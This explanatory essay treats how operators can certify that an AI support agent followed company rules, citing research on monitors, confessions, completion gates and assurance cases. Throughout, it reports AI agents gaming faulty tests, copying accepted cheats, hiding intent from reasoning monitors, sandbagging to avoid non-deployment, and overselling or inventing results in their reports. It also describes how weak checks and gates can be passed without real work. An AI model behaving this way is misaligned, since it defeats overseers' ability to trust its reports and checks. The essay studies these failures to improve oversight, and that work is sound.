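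Imagine three suppliers whose audited logs show that a diagnostic followed 90%, 60% and 30% of repairs. If nobody publishes a log, the phone company expects the average, 60%, from each, so the best supplier gains by publishing. The company then expects 45% from the two that stay silent, so the supplier with 60% publishes too. The company can now infer the last supplier's record from its silence.

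The argument requires that publishing costs little, that nobody can forge the logs, and that the company knows they exist. It also changes if the company can read only part of the evidence. Milgrom shows that if the buyer can take in only k pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the k most favourable and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Likewise, ten certified runs chosen by a supplier show how good its best runs are, but the others may be much worse.

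Silence is weaker evidence if the proof may not exist. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would not harm the firm's business. One of his explanations is that investors cannot tell whether a silent manager has any news. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a similar case in which a seller's product test is sometimes inconclusive. A seller who learns that the quality is low stays silent, and buyers cannot tell this from an inconclusive test, so they rate the product higher than it deserves, though lower than if the seller had proof of high quality.

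How much lower depends on how often honest parties have proof. Suppose customers skip the diagnostic in 5% of calls with a repair, and a supplier shows the phone's log whenever the log exists and confirms the test. If logs exist for a proportion q of compliant calls, the chance of a violation when the supplier shows nothing is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95(1 − q)).

| Compliant calls with a log | Chance of a violation if the supplier shows no log |
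|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even when nine out of ten compliant calls have a log, most calls without one are compliant. Michigan's fraud system treated unanswered questionnaires as if every honest claimant would have answered, as in the bottom row. The phone company can make a missing log more informative by improving its logs, but it would be wrong to act as though they were already complete.

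People also tend to make the opposite mistake of reading too little into silence. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had participants play a simple disclosure game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback. An operator should therefore not rely on readers to notice that a certificate is missing. If the monitor lists the rule as unresolved and reports how often compliant runs lack the evidence, readers can judge what the missing certificate means.

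### How trained models respond to verdicts

All these calculations describe agents that weigh gains against losses. A deployed language model pays no fine, but a monitor's verdicts can affect the model's behaviour if developers use them as a reward in training, or if the model reads them while it works.

In training, a penalty can change the detection rate (d in the formula) as well as the behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025), who added a monitor of a model's written reasoning to its training reward. Under strong optimisation, the agents kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid their intention. The detection rate fell because the operator penalised what the monitor detected.

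Vaid's own 17 experiments concern verdicts that agents read during a task. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An automatic check accepted code that passed the visible tests and rejected the rest. It therefore rejected every honest submission and accepted the cheating ones, so a was 1 and d was 0, and no fine based on this check could have made honesty more rewarding than cheating.

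Some of the agents' behaviour fits the theory. Vaid told 68 agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 30 of them cheated. Of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and were not told this, 4 cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail had a smaller effect. When agents saw that six teammates' correct code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record.

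An accepted cheat had a much larger effect. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The table gives the share of agents that cheated in a later experiment with three OpenAI models.

| Accepted cheats in the record | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
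| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

An agent that compares payoffs could react this way, because an accepted cheat shows that cheating succeeds, but it should lose interest in cheating after seeing a cheat fail. In one experiment, Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheating agent had been penalised. Copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer read the code and approved 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In a separate experiment, agents working alone had cheated in 7% of cases.

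Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning. The shared record also shows agents how to cheat, because it includes code that passes a test no correct solution can pass. Agents can still use that method after a cheat is rejected, which would explain why flags gave so little protection. Agents also imitated cheats that had received no verdict. In networks of 256 agents, where no submission carried a label, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. A monitor that publishes the details of a violation as a warning may therefore teach other agents how to commit it. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected cheats from the shared record stops the spread.

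Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. None of the experiments varied the size of a fine or paid for a certificate, so they cannot show what values of f and b would be enough for the other models. They do show that an operator cannot assume a visible penalty will deter cheating.

Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejections if they came early. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the record had marked the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated after a warning, compared with 20% after the same warning when the cheat was unlabelled. Vaid therefore recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

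A false certificate that other agents can read therefore does more harm than the violation it covers. Seeing one accepted cheat raised gpt-5.6-terra's rate of cheating by 41 percentage points, so showing it to ten agents like this facing the same problem would lead to about four more cheats. If each did as much harm as the original, the harm assigned to a false certificate in the earlier decision rule would rise from 200 to about 1,000. The operator should then certify a run without review only if the chance of a violation is below about 0.2%, instead of 1%.

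An accepted cheat can also influence agents after the task ends. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, compared with 32% if they had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. An operator who discovers a false certificate should therefore correct the record and restart the agents that have read it.

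## Evidence supplied by the agent and certificates that are wrong

An operator can correct a false certificate only after someone discovers it is false. The error is hardest to discover when the agent supplied the evidence or the issuer had a reason to be lenient.

### What each kind of evidence proves

Suppose the phone company wants to certify that its agent followed the top-up rule for one sale. It could rely on the agent's own report, a record made by the account system, or an independent re-check.

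| Evidence | Example | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | "I checked the usage before selling" | The agent made this statement | Whether the check took place |
| System's record | The account system logs a usage reading for line L1002 at 14:02 and a sale at 14:05 | Both calls reached the system, in that order, if the log is accurate | Whether the log is complete, and whether these events satisfy the rule |
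| Independent re-check | A reviewer fetches both entries from the account system and applies the rule again | Somebody other than the agent reaches the same verdict from the original evidence | Mistakes that the first check and the re-check share |

Re-checking the current state cannot replace a record of what happened. If a technician tests the customer's connection the next day and finds it fast, the repair worked, but the agent may still have skipped the diagnostic.

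Companies often protect their logs with digital signatures or hash chains. A signature shows who issued a record and that nobody has altered it since. In a hash chain, each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so if someone changes an old entry, the code in the next one no longer matches. Neither method shows that an entry was true when it was written, or that the event it describes satisfied the rule.

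In *PCM* (2026), a protocol in which messages between agents carry their own proof, the proof of the claim "tests passed" is a signed record that a particular command ran and returned the code 0, which normally means success. The protocol rejects some commands because they return 0 whether or not the tests pass. But common test programs accept options that select no tests, and then return 0. The record would be genuine and unaltered, although no test had run.

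A genuine record can also mislead by omission. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) gave agents two versions of the same tool results, one missing a relevant disclosure. In all but one of the categories tested, agents made far fewer exaggerated claims when given the full version. Models that checked the agents' answers against the shortened results were misled too, and reversed most of their verdicts when given the full ones.

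### How OpenAI trains models to confess

The agent's report would be worth more if the agent had a reason to be honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to provide one. The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, a confession, after its main answer:

1. The model answers the user, and its reward for the answer depends on qualities such as correctness and helpfulness.
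2. A system message asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists all the instructions, constraints and objectives that the answer should have met, including implicit ones.
4. For each of them, it reports whether the answer complied, and why.
5. It lists any uncertainties, ambiguities and difficult judgement calls.
6. A separate reward model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. This score has no effect on the reward for the answer.

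Like a two-sided monitor's report, the result confirms compliance with some objectives and notes failure on others. The model keeps whatever reward its answer earned, even if it admits failure.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences, although the real lengths were different. In its confession, it reported that it had not met this constraint.

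OpenAI used the same kind of task to test what happens when the grader is poor. A weaker model, bad at counting, graded both the answers and the confessions. During training, the answers fooled the grader more and more often, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain the difference by comparing the model's options. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 50% chance of tricking the grader, tricking the grader has the higher expected reward. In the confession, however, the model can simply point to the trick, which is easy to explain and verify. Let h be the chance that the grader accepts an honest admission and t the chance that it accepts a false denial. If both earn the same reward when accepted, honesty has the higher expected reward when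 h > t, so the grader can make mistakes as long as it accepts honest admissions at a higher rate than false denials.

This condition is most likely to fail for subtle violations. Suppose a grader would accept a denial 98% of the time because it cannot detect the violation, and would misjudge an honest explanation 10% of the time. Then h is 90%, t is 98%, and training would favour the denial. The experiment on word counts doesn't test this case, because even a weak grader can count the words in a sentence that the confession identifies.

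### What the 4.4% figure means

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI found that the model broke its instructions and did not confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. This is a joint rate: it counts cases in which both things happened, as a share of all cases. An operator who reads a claim of compliance needs a different figure, the chance that the claim is false:

Pr(violation | no confession) = Pr(violation and no confession) / Pr(no confession).

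The same joint rate is compatible with very different answers. The table assumes that the model never confesses to a violation it did not commit.

| Cases with a violation | Violations left unconfessed | Claims of compliance that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44% | 4.7% |
| 50% | 8.8% | 8.1% |
| 90% | 4.9% | 31% |

In the first row, the model does not report almost half of its violations, yet few of its claims are false because it rarely breaks a rule. In the last row, it reports nearly all its violations, but so many cases contain one that almost a third of its claims are false. An operator cannot tell from the 4.4% figure which of these situations applies, and the mix of cases in ordinary use will differ from the mix in tests meant to provoke violations.

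*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) provides the counts needed for the second calculation, though its model was only asked to report open matters and received no special training. The experiment used 100 invented logs in which an agent sends a query, then a broader one whose results never arrive. The user then asks a question that only the broader query's results can answer. In a matching set of 100 logs, the results do arrive. The model, gpt-5.6-sol, had to answer the question and attach a structured record that either listed what remained open or stated that nothing did.

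The record included a declaration that nothing was open for 71 of the 100 logs with a missing result and for 99 of the 100 complete ones. Of these 170 declarations, 71 (42%) were false. If only 5% of logs had a missing result, 3.6% of the declarations would be false. A declaration would then lower the operator's estimate of the chance of a missing result only from 5% to 3.6%, so it is close to worthless as evidence.

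The record also added nothing that the answer had left out. In a second run, none of the 70 answers that omitted the missing result had a record that mentioned it, and all 30 records that mentioned it accompanied answers that did too. The model could detect the gap, since it answered yes for every log when Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing. A specific question may therefore work better than an open one. The phone company could ask "Which entry in the phone's log shows a diagnostic after the last repair?" instead of "Is anything unresolved?", and then look up the entry.

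### Later results on self-reports

Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, but after misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to name the objective it had failed. Results got worse in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), in which the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. It often admitted to giving wrong answers but not that it had done so to stay below the limit. Admitting the wrong answers is enough to check compliance with a rule about conduct, but checking a rule against deceiving the operator requires the model to admit why it gave them.

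It is also unclear how much of the improvement is due to honesty. OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not detected. Training may therefore have taught the model to check its answers more thoroughly, which would help with ordinary errors but not with deliberate concealment.

A model might also be honest only while it expects a reward for honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gave models different beliefs about what their grader valued. A checkpoint from late in training was much more sensitive to these beliefs than an early one, and its rate of broken promises fell to 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Confession training rewards honesty directly, so good results during training do not show what such a model would report if it believed nobody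 was grading it.

Asking a model whether it cheated is unreliable. The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all its capability evaluations. Less than half the time, the models acknowledged afterwards that their behaviour was wrong, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which compares 44 model versions on tasks with a faulty test, found that agents mentioned the fault in about 83% of final reports when they had not cheated, but in only 51% when they had. Omitting the fault was almost three times as common after cheating. An operator who knows about a problem can treat a report that omits it as a reason to look closer.

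Models can also confess to things they have not done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), when asked about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, such as inventing citations, Llama-3.3-70B admitted to them in 17.5 to 20% of its answers. Two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. An operator who penalised every confession would sometimes punish a compliant agent, and would remove the protection that gives agents a reason to confess.

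*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead puts the honest reporter in added weights that are switched off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter cannot change how the model does that task. Like a confession, the report still needs evidence from another source before it can support a certificate.

### Claims that the work is finished

Most of the evidence on false reports comes from coding agents, because people can check the reports by running the code. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the research organisation Transluce used a language model to look for overselling, meaning statements that make the work sound more complete or better tested than the trace supports. The paper reports overselling in 34.7% of 4,788 public sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the figures were 5.7% and 0.1%.

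In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview the user and record the user's decisions in a file that other agents would follow. Because of a broken tool, all sixteen questions came back with empty answers. The agent made up a choice for each, attributed it to the user and saved the file. Another agent reading that file could not have known that the user had never answered.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer had corrected or objected to an agent. Inaccurate reporting by the agent played a part in 22.6% of them, and this share grew over time even as the overall rate of such episodes fell. The figure covers only misreports that a developer noticed and objected to, so it is not the rate at which agents misreport. The two studies are not fully independent, because both include sessions from the public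 collection SWE-chat.

Results from controlled tests are mixed. In *GameSWE* (2026), agents modified video games they could not run. Of 617 failed attempts, agents submitted 432 as complete, and in at least 191 they stated that their checks had passed or that they had verified the work. By contrast, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) offered 14 agent configurations a shortcut that would make unfinished work look finished. Each configuration had 12 runs, and most had none in which they took the shortcut and reported success. Agents seem more likely to rely on a check that is too weak than to lie about an obvious shortcut.

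Even a check that really took place can prove little. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examined 893 runs in which an agent's own test had passed. When the agent had run the module or file containing the hidden grading tests, 28% of its solutions still failed those tests. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents built software in stages, the result of an agent's last test barely predicted whether it would pass the hidden tests. Agents passed 52.9% of the time when their last test had succeeded and 47.9% of the time when it had failed.

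Gao (2026), in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, shows how this can happen. The task was to fix a command called "flush", which should push waiting output through to its destination. The test wrote some text, called flush, wrote more text, and then checked whether any output had been pushed through. Qwen3-Coder left flush broken but made every write push its output through, so the test passed because of the writes. When Gao cleared the earlier output events just before calling flush, the same repair failed. The phone company would make the equivalent mistake if it accepted a speed test from before the repair as the diagnostic that should have followed it.

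A correct verdict can also rest on incorrect evidence. In another of Gao's experiments, models read test records and gave 122 verdicts, all correct. But 16 responses misreported the facts, and 11 others claimed more than the records supported. A reviewer should therefore check the evidence a certificate cites as well as its verdict.

### Completion gates

Many agent systems treat a task as finished when the agent reports that it is. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) replaces this report with a gate, which is a separate check of the result. If the result fails, the agent tries again, up to a fixed limit. The gate has no access to the agent's account of its work, and the agent cannot edit the gate or its reference data. A task counts as done only if the log contains a passing verdict from the gate.

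The gate has three possible verdicts: pass, reject and incapacity. It may return incapacity only if the system called it incorrectly or one of its own files is missing. If the agent's work is missing, the gate rejects it, because producing that work was the agent's job. This reason does not apply to a missing phone log, which the agent had no duty to produce.

Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that no task can finish without a passing verdict, but not that the verdict is right. They describe two faults that let bad work through:

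- A vacuous check passes when the thing it should examine is absent. One gate was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the types of citation in its reference list. It never examined an invented case from an unknown series of law reports. The remedy is to require that there be something to check.
- A self-attested check applies a strict test to a value that the agent supplied. If the phone company's gate took the time of the last repair from a field that the agent fills in, the agent could enter a time before the last speed test. The remedy is to take the time from the phone's log.

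The researchers found 47 vacuous gates in 57 of their own loops, all in code that had already passed review. After repairing the gates, they damaged finished work in 209 ways that the gates should have caught, and all 209 were caught. But when they introduced a new kind of damage without changing the gates, the gates accepted 23.3% of the damaged work, so the earlier perfect score had shown only that the repairs worked against the faults that had prompted them.

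Repeated attempts make a wrong certificate more likely. If a gate wrongly accepts 23.3% of bad work and its errors are independent, an agent that submits bad work three times has a 55% chance of getting it accepted at least once (1 − 0.767³). An operator should therefore record the number of attempts with the certificate. Adding a language model as a second judge cannot increase false acceptances if the gate and the model must both approve the work, though it can cause more false rejections.

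A passing verdict also applies only to the version the gate examined. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes an agent that passed a completion gate, ran further tests that changed its work, and then failed the final grading. Gao avoids this problem by counting a test result only if it carries a code calculated from the program's final version. For the telecom agent, a certificate that the last repair had a diagnostic would have to lapse if the customer made another repair.

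### Certifiers with a reason to be lenient

Even a certifier with good evidence may not report it honestly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied environmental audits in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants chose and paid their own auditors. Auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, but the share was 59% in independent measurements.

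In a two-year experiment, the researchers changed the arrangement for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended partly on their accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Because the researchers introduced the changes mostly together, the overall result does not show how much each contributed.

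The phone company would recreate the old system in Gujarat if it let the supplier of its support agent choose and pay for the monitor. A monitor provider that issued fewer certificates could lose the contract. The company should select the monitor itself and pay the same fee whatever the monitor's verdicts. If the company trains the monitor, it should reward accuracy, not the number of certificates issued or uninterrupted sales.

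Lenient certification also affects who applies for it. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) compared websites with and without a privacy seal from the company TRUSTe. The certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. TRUSTe did little to verify the sites' conduct, and a seal is most useful to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust.

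Suppose, for example, that 10 of 100 agent suppliers are unreliable. Six of these apply for a certificate, but only 18 of the 90 reliable suppliers do, because the others already have a good reputation. If the certifier approves everyone, 25% of certified suppliers are unreliable, compared with 5% of the rest. If it rejects 90% of the unreliable applicants, only about 3% of certified suppliers are unreliable. The operator can also avoid the problem by checking every supplier or choosing which ones to check, instead of waiting for applications.

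### Re-checking certificates

Random re-checks can reveal both dishonest certifiers and honest ones with a faulty method. After the monitor has issued its certificates, the operator draws some at random, and somebody re-examines those runs using evidence that neither the agent nor the monitor could have written. If x of m re-checked certificates are false, x/m estimates the chance that a certificate is false. OpenAI's joint rate could not provide this figure, and the operator needs no separate estimate of how often the agent breaks the rule. By the earlier formula, 299 independent certificates without an error would put the rate below 1% with 95% confidence, provided that the re-check would have caught every error.

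Re-checks can also deter false certificates. If a certifier gains 10 from each false certificate and the operator re-checks 5% of all certificates, the penalty for each false one found must exceed 200, by the earlier condition for fines. The certifier must not know in advance which certificates the operator will re-check, or it could be careful only with those.

The re-check also needs testing. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) does this with pairs of traces that differ in a single respect. In one pair, the agent denies in both traces that it sent anything to outsiders, but only one trace contains such a message. A verifier gains credit for detecting the false denial and loses credit for flagging the true one, so it cannot score well by flagging every denial.

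As with the evacuation system, the tests should include work known to be correct. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) reports that a fault in the testing program made many valid tests fail on every piece of software, including the reference version. The fault affected 282 of the 323 tests that the researchers had counted as invalid, and the release gate had counted those failures against the software. If a re-check rejects a run known to be compliant, the operator should repair the re-check before withdrawing any certificates.

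## Assurance cases updated while the system runs

A certificate that has passed a re-check still covers only one rule in one run. To claim that the deployed agent follows company policy, an operator needs an argument that leads from many such verdicts to a conclusion about the agent as a whole. Engineers call this argument, written out with its evidence, an assurance case, or a safety case if the claim concerns safety. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts: a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that connects the two.

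A claim also needs a scope. Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable only if it specifies the policy and version, the actions and period, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim must also identify the agent. Huang treats a deployment as a combination of a model with its settings, a prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and an environment that includes the customers. The claim "Our support agent follows the rules" specifies almost none of this.

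### A small case for the telecom agent

Suppose the phone company makes this claim: "In November, version 7 of the agent followed each of the top-up, restoration and diagnostic rules in at least 90% of the cases where it applied." In this invented month, version 7 handled 10,000 calls and sold extra data 400 times. In 300 of the calls, the customer made one repair, and the company has the phone's log for 120 of those calls.

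| Branch of the case | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the line's usage before each sale | 400 certificates, matched with 400 sales in the billing system | Certificates |
| The agent restored no line after reading that its contract had ended | No flags in 10,000 calls | Absence of flags |
| The monitor would have flagged a forbidden restoration | None | Nothing |
| A diagnostic followed the repair in the 120 calls with a phone log | 114 certificates and 6 flags | Certificates |
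| A diagnostic followed the repair in the other 180 calls | None | Nothing |

The top-up branch needs the billing system as well as the certificates. If the agent's own log were the only record, the agent could have made another sale without leaving a trace. Zhao proves that if a violation could occur without changing any independent record, no sound rule can declare the claim supported. Signing the log doesn't help. Zhao cites an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent system's own log exposed none of 28 omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the system exposed all 28.

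The restoration branch is no stronger than any other clean record. The company could strengthen it by counting the calls that involved an ended contract and testing the monitor on known violations.

The agent complied with the diagnostic rule in 95% of the logged calls, but the share for all 300 repairs could be anywhere from 38% to 98%. The claim covers all three rules, so the certificates for sales cannot make up for the missing phone logs. For now, the company can defend only a narrower claim about sales in November. Extending that claim to December would also require assuming that the deployment and the calls stay much the same.

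### From runtime certification to AI systems

Rushby (2008), in *Runtime Certification*, proposed checking such assumptions while a system runs. He writes an assurance case as a theorem:

A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R

The design S meets the requirement R if the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ hold. Once engineers write down the assumptions, they can build monitors for them. Rushby expects violated assumptions to be the main cause of failure in certified software.

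Some assumptions are hard to monitor. In 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth pitched wildly after a navigation unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers. The restart procedure assumed at most one would be faulty, and Rushby notes that it would not have been feasible to monitor this assumption directly, because a system cannot always tell which of its components have failed. The phone company would have a similar problem if it assumed its contract records were up to date and had no other source to check them against.

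A case can also fail when every component meets its requirements. In the same year, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A computer had issued the right commands to the pumps but could not transmit them. Because the requirements were faulty, a monitor checking the computer against them would have found nothing. Rushby suggests monitoring the system's function instead, for example by checking that the pumps run at least once an hour.

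*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) extended the idea to the whole case, which engineers would keep revising during operation. This was needed because safety cases typically support approval at design time, but systems change in operation (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023, *Dynamic Assurance Cases*). *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) then linked measurements from operation to particular elements of the case, so that new measurements update the estimated risks.

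In the more recent *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) try to automate the revisions. They attach monitors and confidence thresholds to individual claims, and the software reopens a claim for review if an assumption fails or confidence drops below a threshold such as 0.95. So far they have built only the design-time part and demonstrated it on an inspection robot for nuclear sites.

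Lee and colleagues explain why AI systems need such revisions more than aircraft do. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and an outside provider may update the model without telling the company that uses it. Their example safety case also shows how easily a claim can go beyond its evidence. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of tenders with GPT-4o, and the new process was claimed to be "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. The safety case cites inconsistency between reviewers of 2.8%, compared with 3.0% for two humans. These figures are evidence of consistency but not of fairness, because two reviewers who agree can both be unfair.

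### Confidence that rises and falls

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, offer a detailed method for updating such a case with numbers. They attach a safety performance indicator, a measurement with a threshold, to a claim. At regular intervals, a monitor counts how often the system stayed within the threshold (r) and how often it did not (s). Subjective logic, a way of calculating with uncertain beliefs, turns these counts into an opinion with three parts that add up to 1:

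- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The prior weight W determines how quickly uncertainty shrinks and is usually 2 for a yes/no claim. If an agent met a rule in 98 cases and violated it in none, belief is 98/100 = 0.98, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 0.02. With no data, uncertainty is 1.

The opinion is better suited to a claim about the next case than to the claim that the agent always complies. With 999 compliant cases and one violation, belief is 0.997, even though the violation has already made "the agent always complies" false. A belief of 0.98 therefore does not mean a 98% chance that the agent always complies. Adding half of the uncertainty to the belief gives the expected chance that the agent will comply in the next case, which is 0.99 after the 98 clean cases.

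Herd and Heinemann add each new set of counts to the old ones, as ordinary updating would, and then apply a penalty for violations. The penalty moves some of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief from the latest window, and leaves the uncertainty unchanged.

Suppose the next window has nine compliant cases and one violation. That window alone gives a disbelief of 1/12. For illustration, assume the rule moves exactly this share of the belief.

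| Stage | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the window | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.020 |
| After adding the counts | 0.973 | 0.009 | 0.018 |
| After the penalty | 0.892 | 0.090 | 0.018 |

The penalty makes one violation count about as much as ten. With ordinary counting, belief would return to 0.98 after 40 more clean cases, but with the penalty it takes about 490. This gives the operator a prompt warning, as Herd and Heinemann intend, but the belief figure no longer estimates how often the agent complies.

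The length of the window also affects the result. If the operator evaluated the next 100 cases as a single window with one violation, belief would be 0.975. With ten windows of ten cases and the violation in the last one, belief would be 0.903. An operator who can choose the window length after seeing the data can therefore make the same violation look more or less serious.

Herd and Heinemann demonstrate the method on software that helps a simulated car recognise roadworks by detecting traffic cones. In tests before deployment, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The formula gives an opinion of 0.9558 belief, 0.0434 disbelief and 0.0008 uncertainty. The researchers then increase the uncertainty because the test data might be poor. During a drive, the monitor examines windows of ten video frames and counts a frame as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones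 within a set distance.

In a scene where the detector made errors on several cones, probably because some hid others, belief in the claim fell and then slowly recovered. In other scenarios, belief fell as violations accumulated and rose during a stretch without any. After a short night drive, much uncertainty remained because the monitor had collected little evidence. The rule worked as designed, but these runs don't test whether the confidence figures predict how well the detector will do next.

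The threshold is a weakness in the example. The detector missed only about 4% of the cones in tests before deployment, but if it missed 40% in every frame once deployed, it would never cause a violation, and belief in its performance would keep rising. The monitor can also identify missed cones only because the simulator supplies their true positions. On a real road, it would need another source for those positions, just as the telecom monitor needs the phone's log.

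### Quiet periods counted as proof

If confidence rises whenever no violation is detected, it can rise even when the system has not been tested. Herd and Heinemann describe a lack of violations as weak evidence that accumulates, but their formula gives every frame without a violation the same weight. If a frame contains no cones, the monitor sets the share of missed cones to zero and counts the frame as a success. Starting with no data, the formula would produce a belief of 0.998 in a cone detector after 1,000 frames of empty road, even though the detector had not encountered any cones.

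The same calculation would give a belief of 0.93 that Huang's telecom agent follows the restoration rule, even though the agent broke it at nearly every opportunity. The belief drops to 0.06 if we count only the runs where the rule applied. Confidence would also rise throughout an outage in which the monitor received no data.

The remedy is to count only cases where the rule applied and the monitor could see what happened. A certificate adds one to r, and a confirmed violation adds one to s. Cases where the rule did not apply or the verdict is unresolved add to neither, but the operator reports their numbers separately.

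For the diagnostic rule in November, this makes a considerable difference:

| Method | Compliant (r) | Violated (s) | Belief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every call without a flag as compliant | 9,994 | 6 | 0.999 | 0.0002 |
| Count only repairs with a phone log | 114 | 6 | 0.934 | 0.016 |

Even the lower figure needs a note that the company observed only 40% of the repairs. The uncertainty of 0.016 accounts for the sample size but not for the 180 repairs without a log. The 120 logged repairs are a fair sample if logs go missing at random, but if they go missing mainly on old phones, where diagnostics are harder to run, the true compliance rate could be much lower.

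Under this remedy, the opinion stays the same when no new evidence arrives, so an old result could keep its full weight for years. Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing uncertainty as evidence ages. For example, if the operator halved the counts each month, then after six months without new cases, the 98 clean cases would give a belief of only 0.43 and an uncertainty of 0.57. The right rate depends on how quickly the agent's surroundings change, which the formula cannot determine.

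### When certificates expire

Age is a crude reason to discount evidence because an agent can change completely overnight. In Huang's ledger, evidence about one deployment does not carry over to another. If a company installs a new model in December, a certificate for a sale in November remains true but loses its value as evidence about the current agent. Revocation, by contrast, withdraws the certificate itself after somebody finds that it was wrong or had no proper basis.

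| Event | Certificates for past runs | Claims about the current agent |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Remain valid | Lose support wherever compliance depends on the model's choices |
| New prompt or policy text | Remain valid for the old wording | Lose support unless the company can show that the change is irrelevant |
| New tool or permission | Remain valid | Lose support from a gate until tests show that the tool cannot bypass it |
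| New types of customer, phone or fault | Remain valid | Lose support for claims about how often violations occur |
| Error in the monitor | Suspend those it could affect and check them again | Lose support until the re-check is complete |
| Late record that contradicts a certificate | Revoke that certificate | Recalculate every claim that cites it |

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that engineers need not re-verify a complete system after updating a learned component if they can show that the new component meets the same obligations to the rest of the system. A new language model rarely comes with such a proof. But a gate that refuses forbidden restorations works the same way whichever model proposes them, so a claim based on the gate can carry over to a new model, unlike a claim that the model itself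 reads the usage before every sale.

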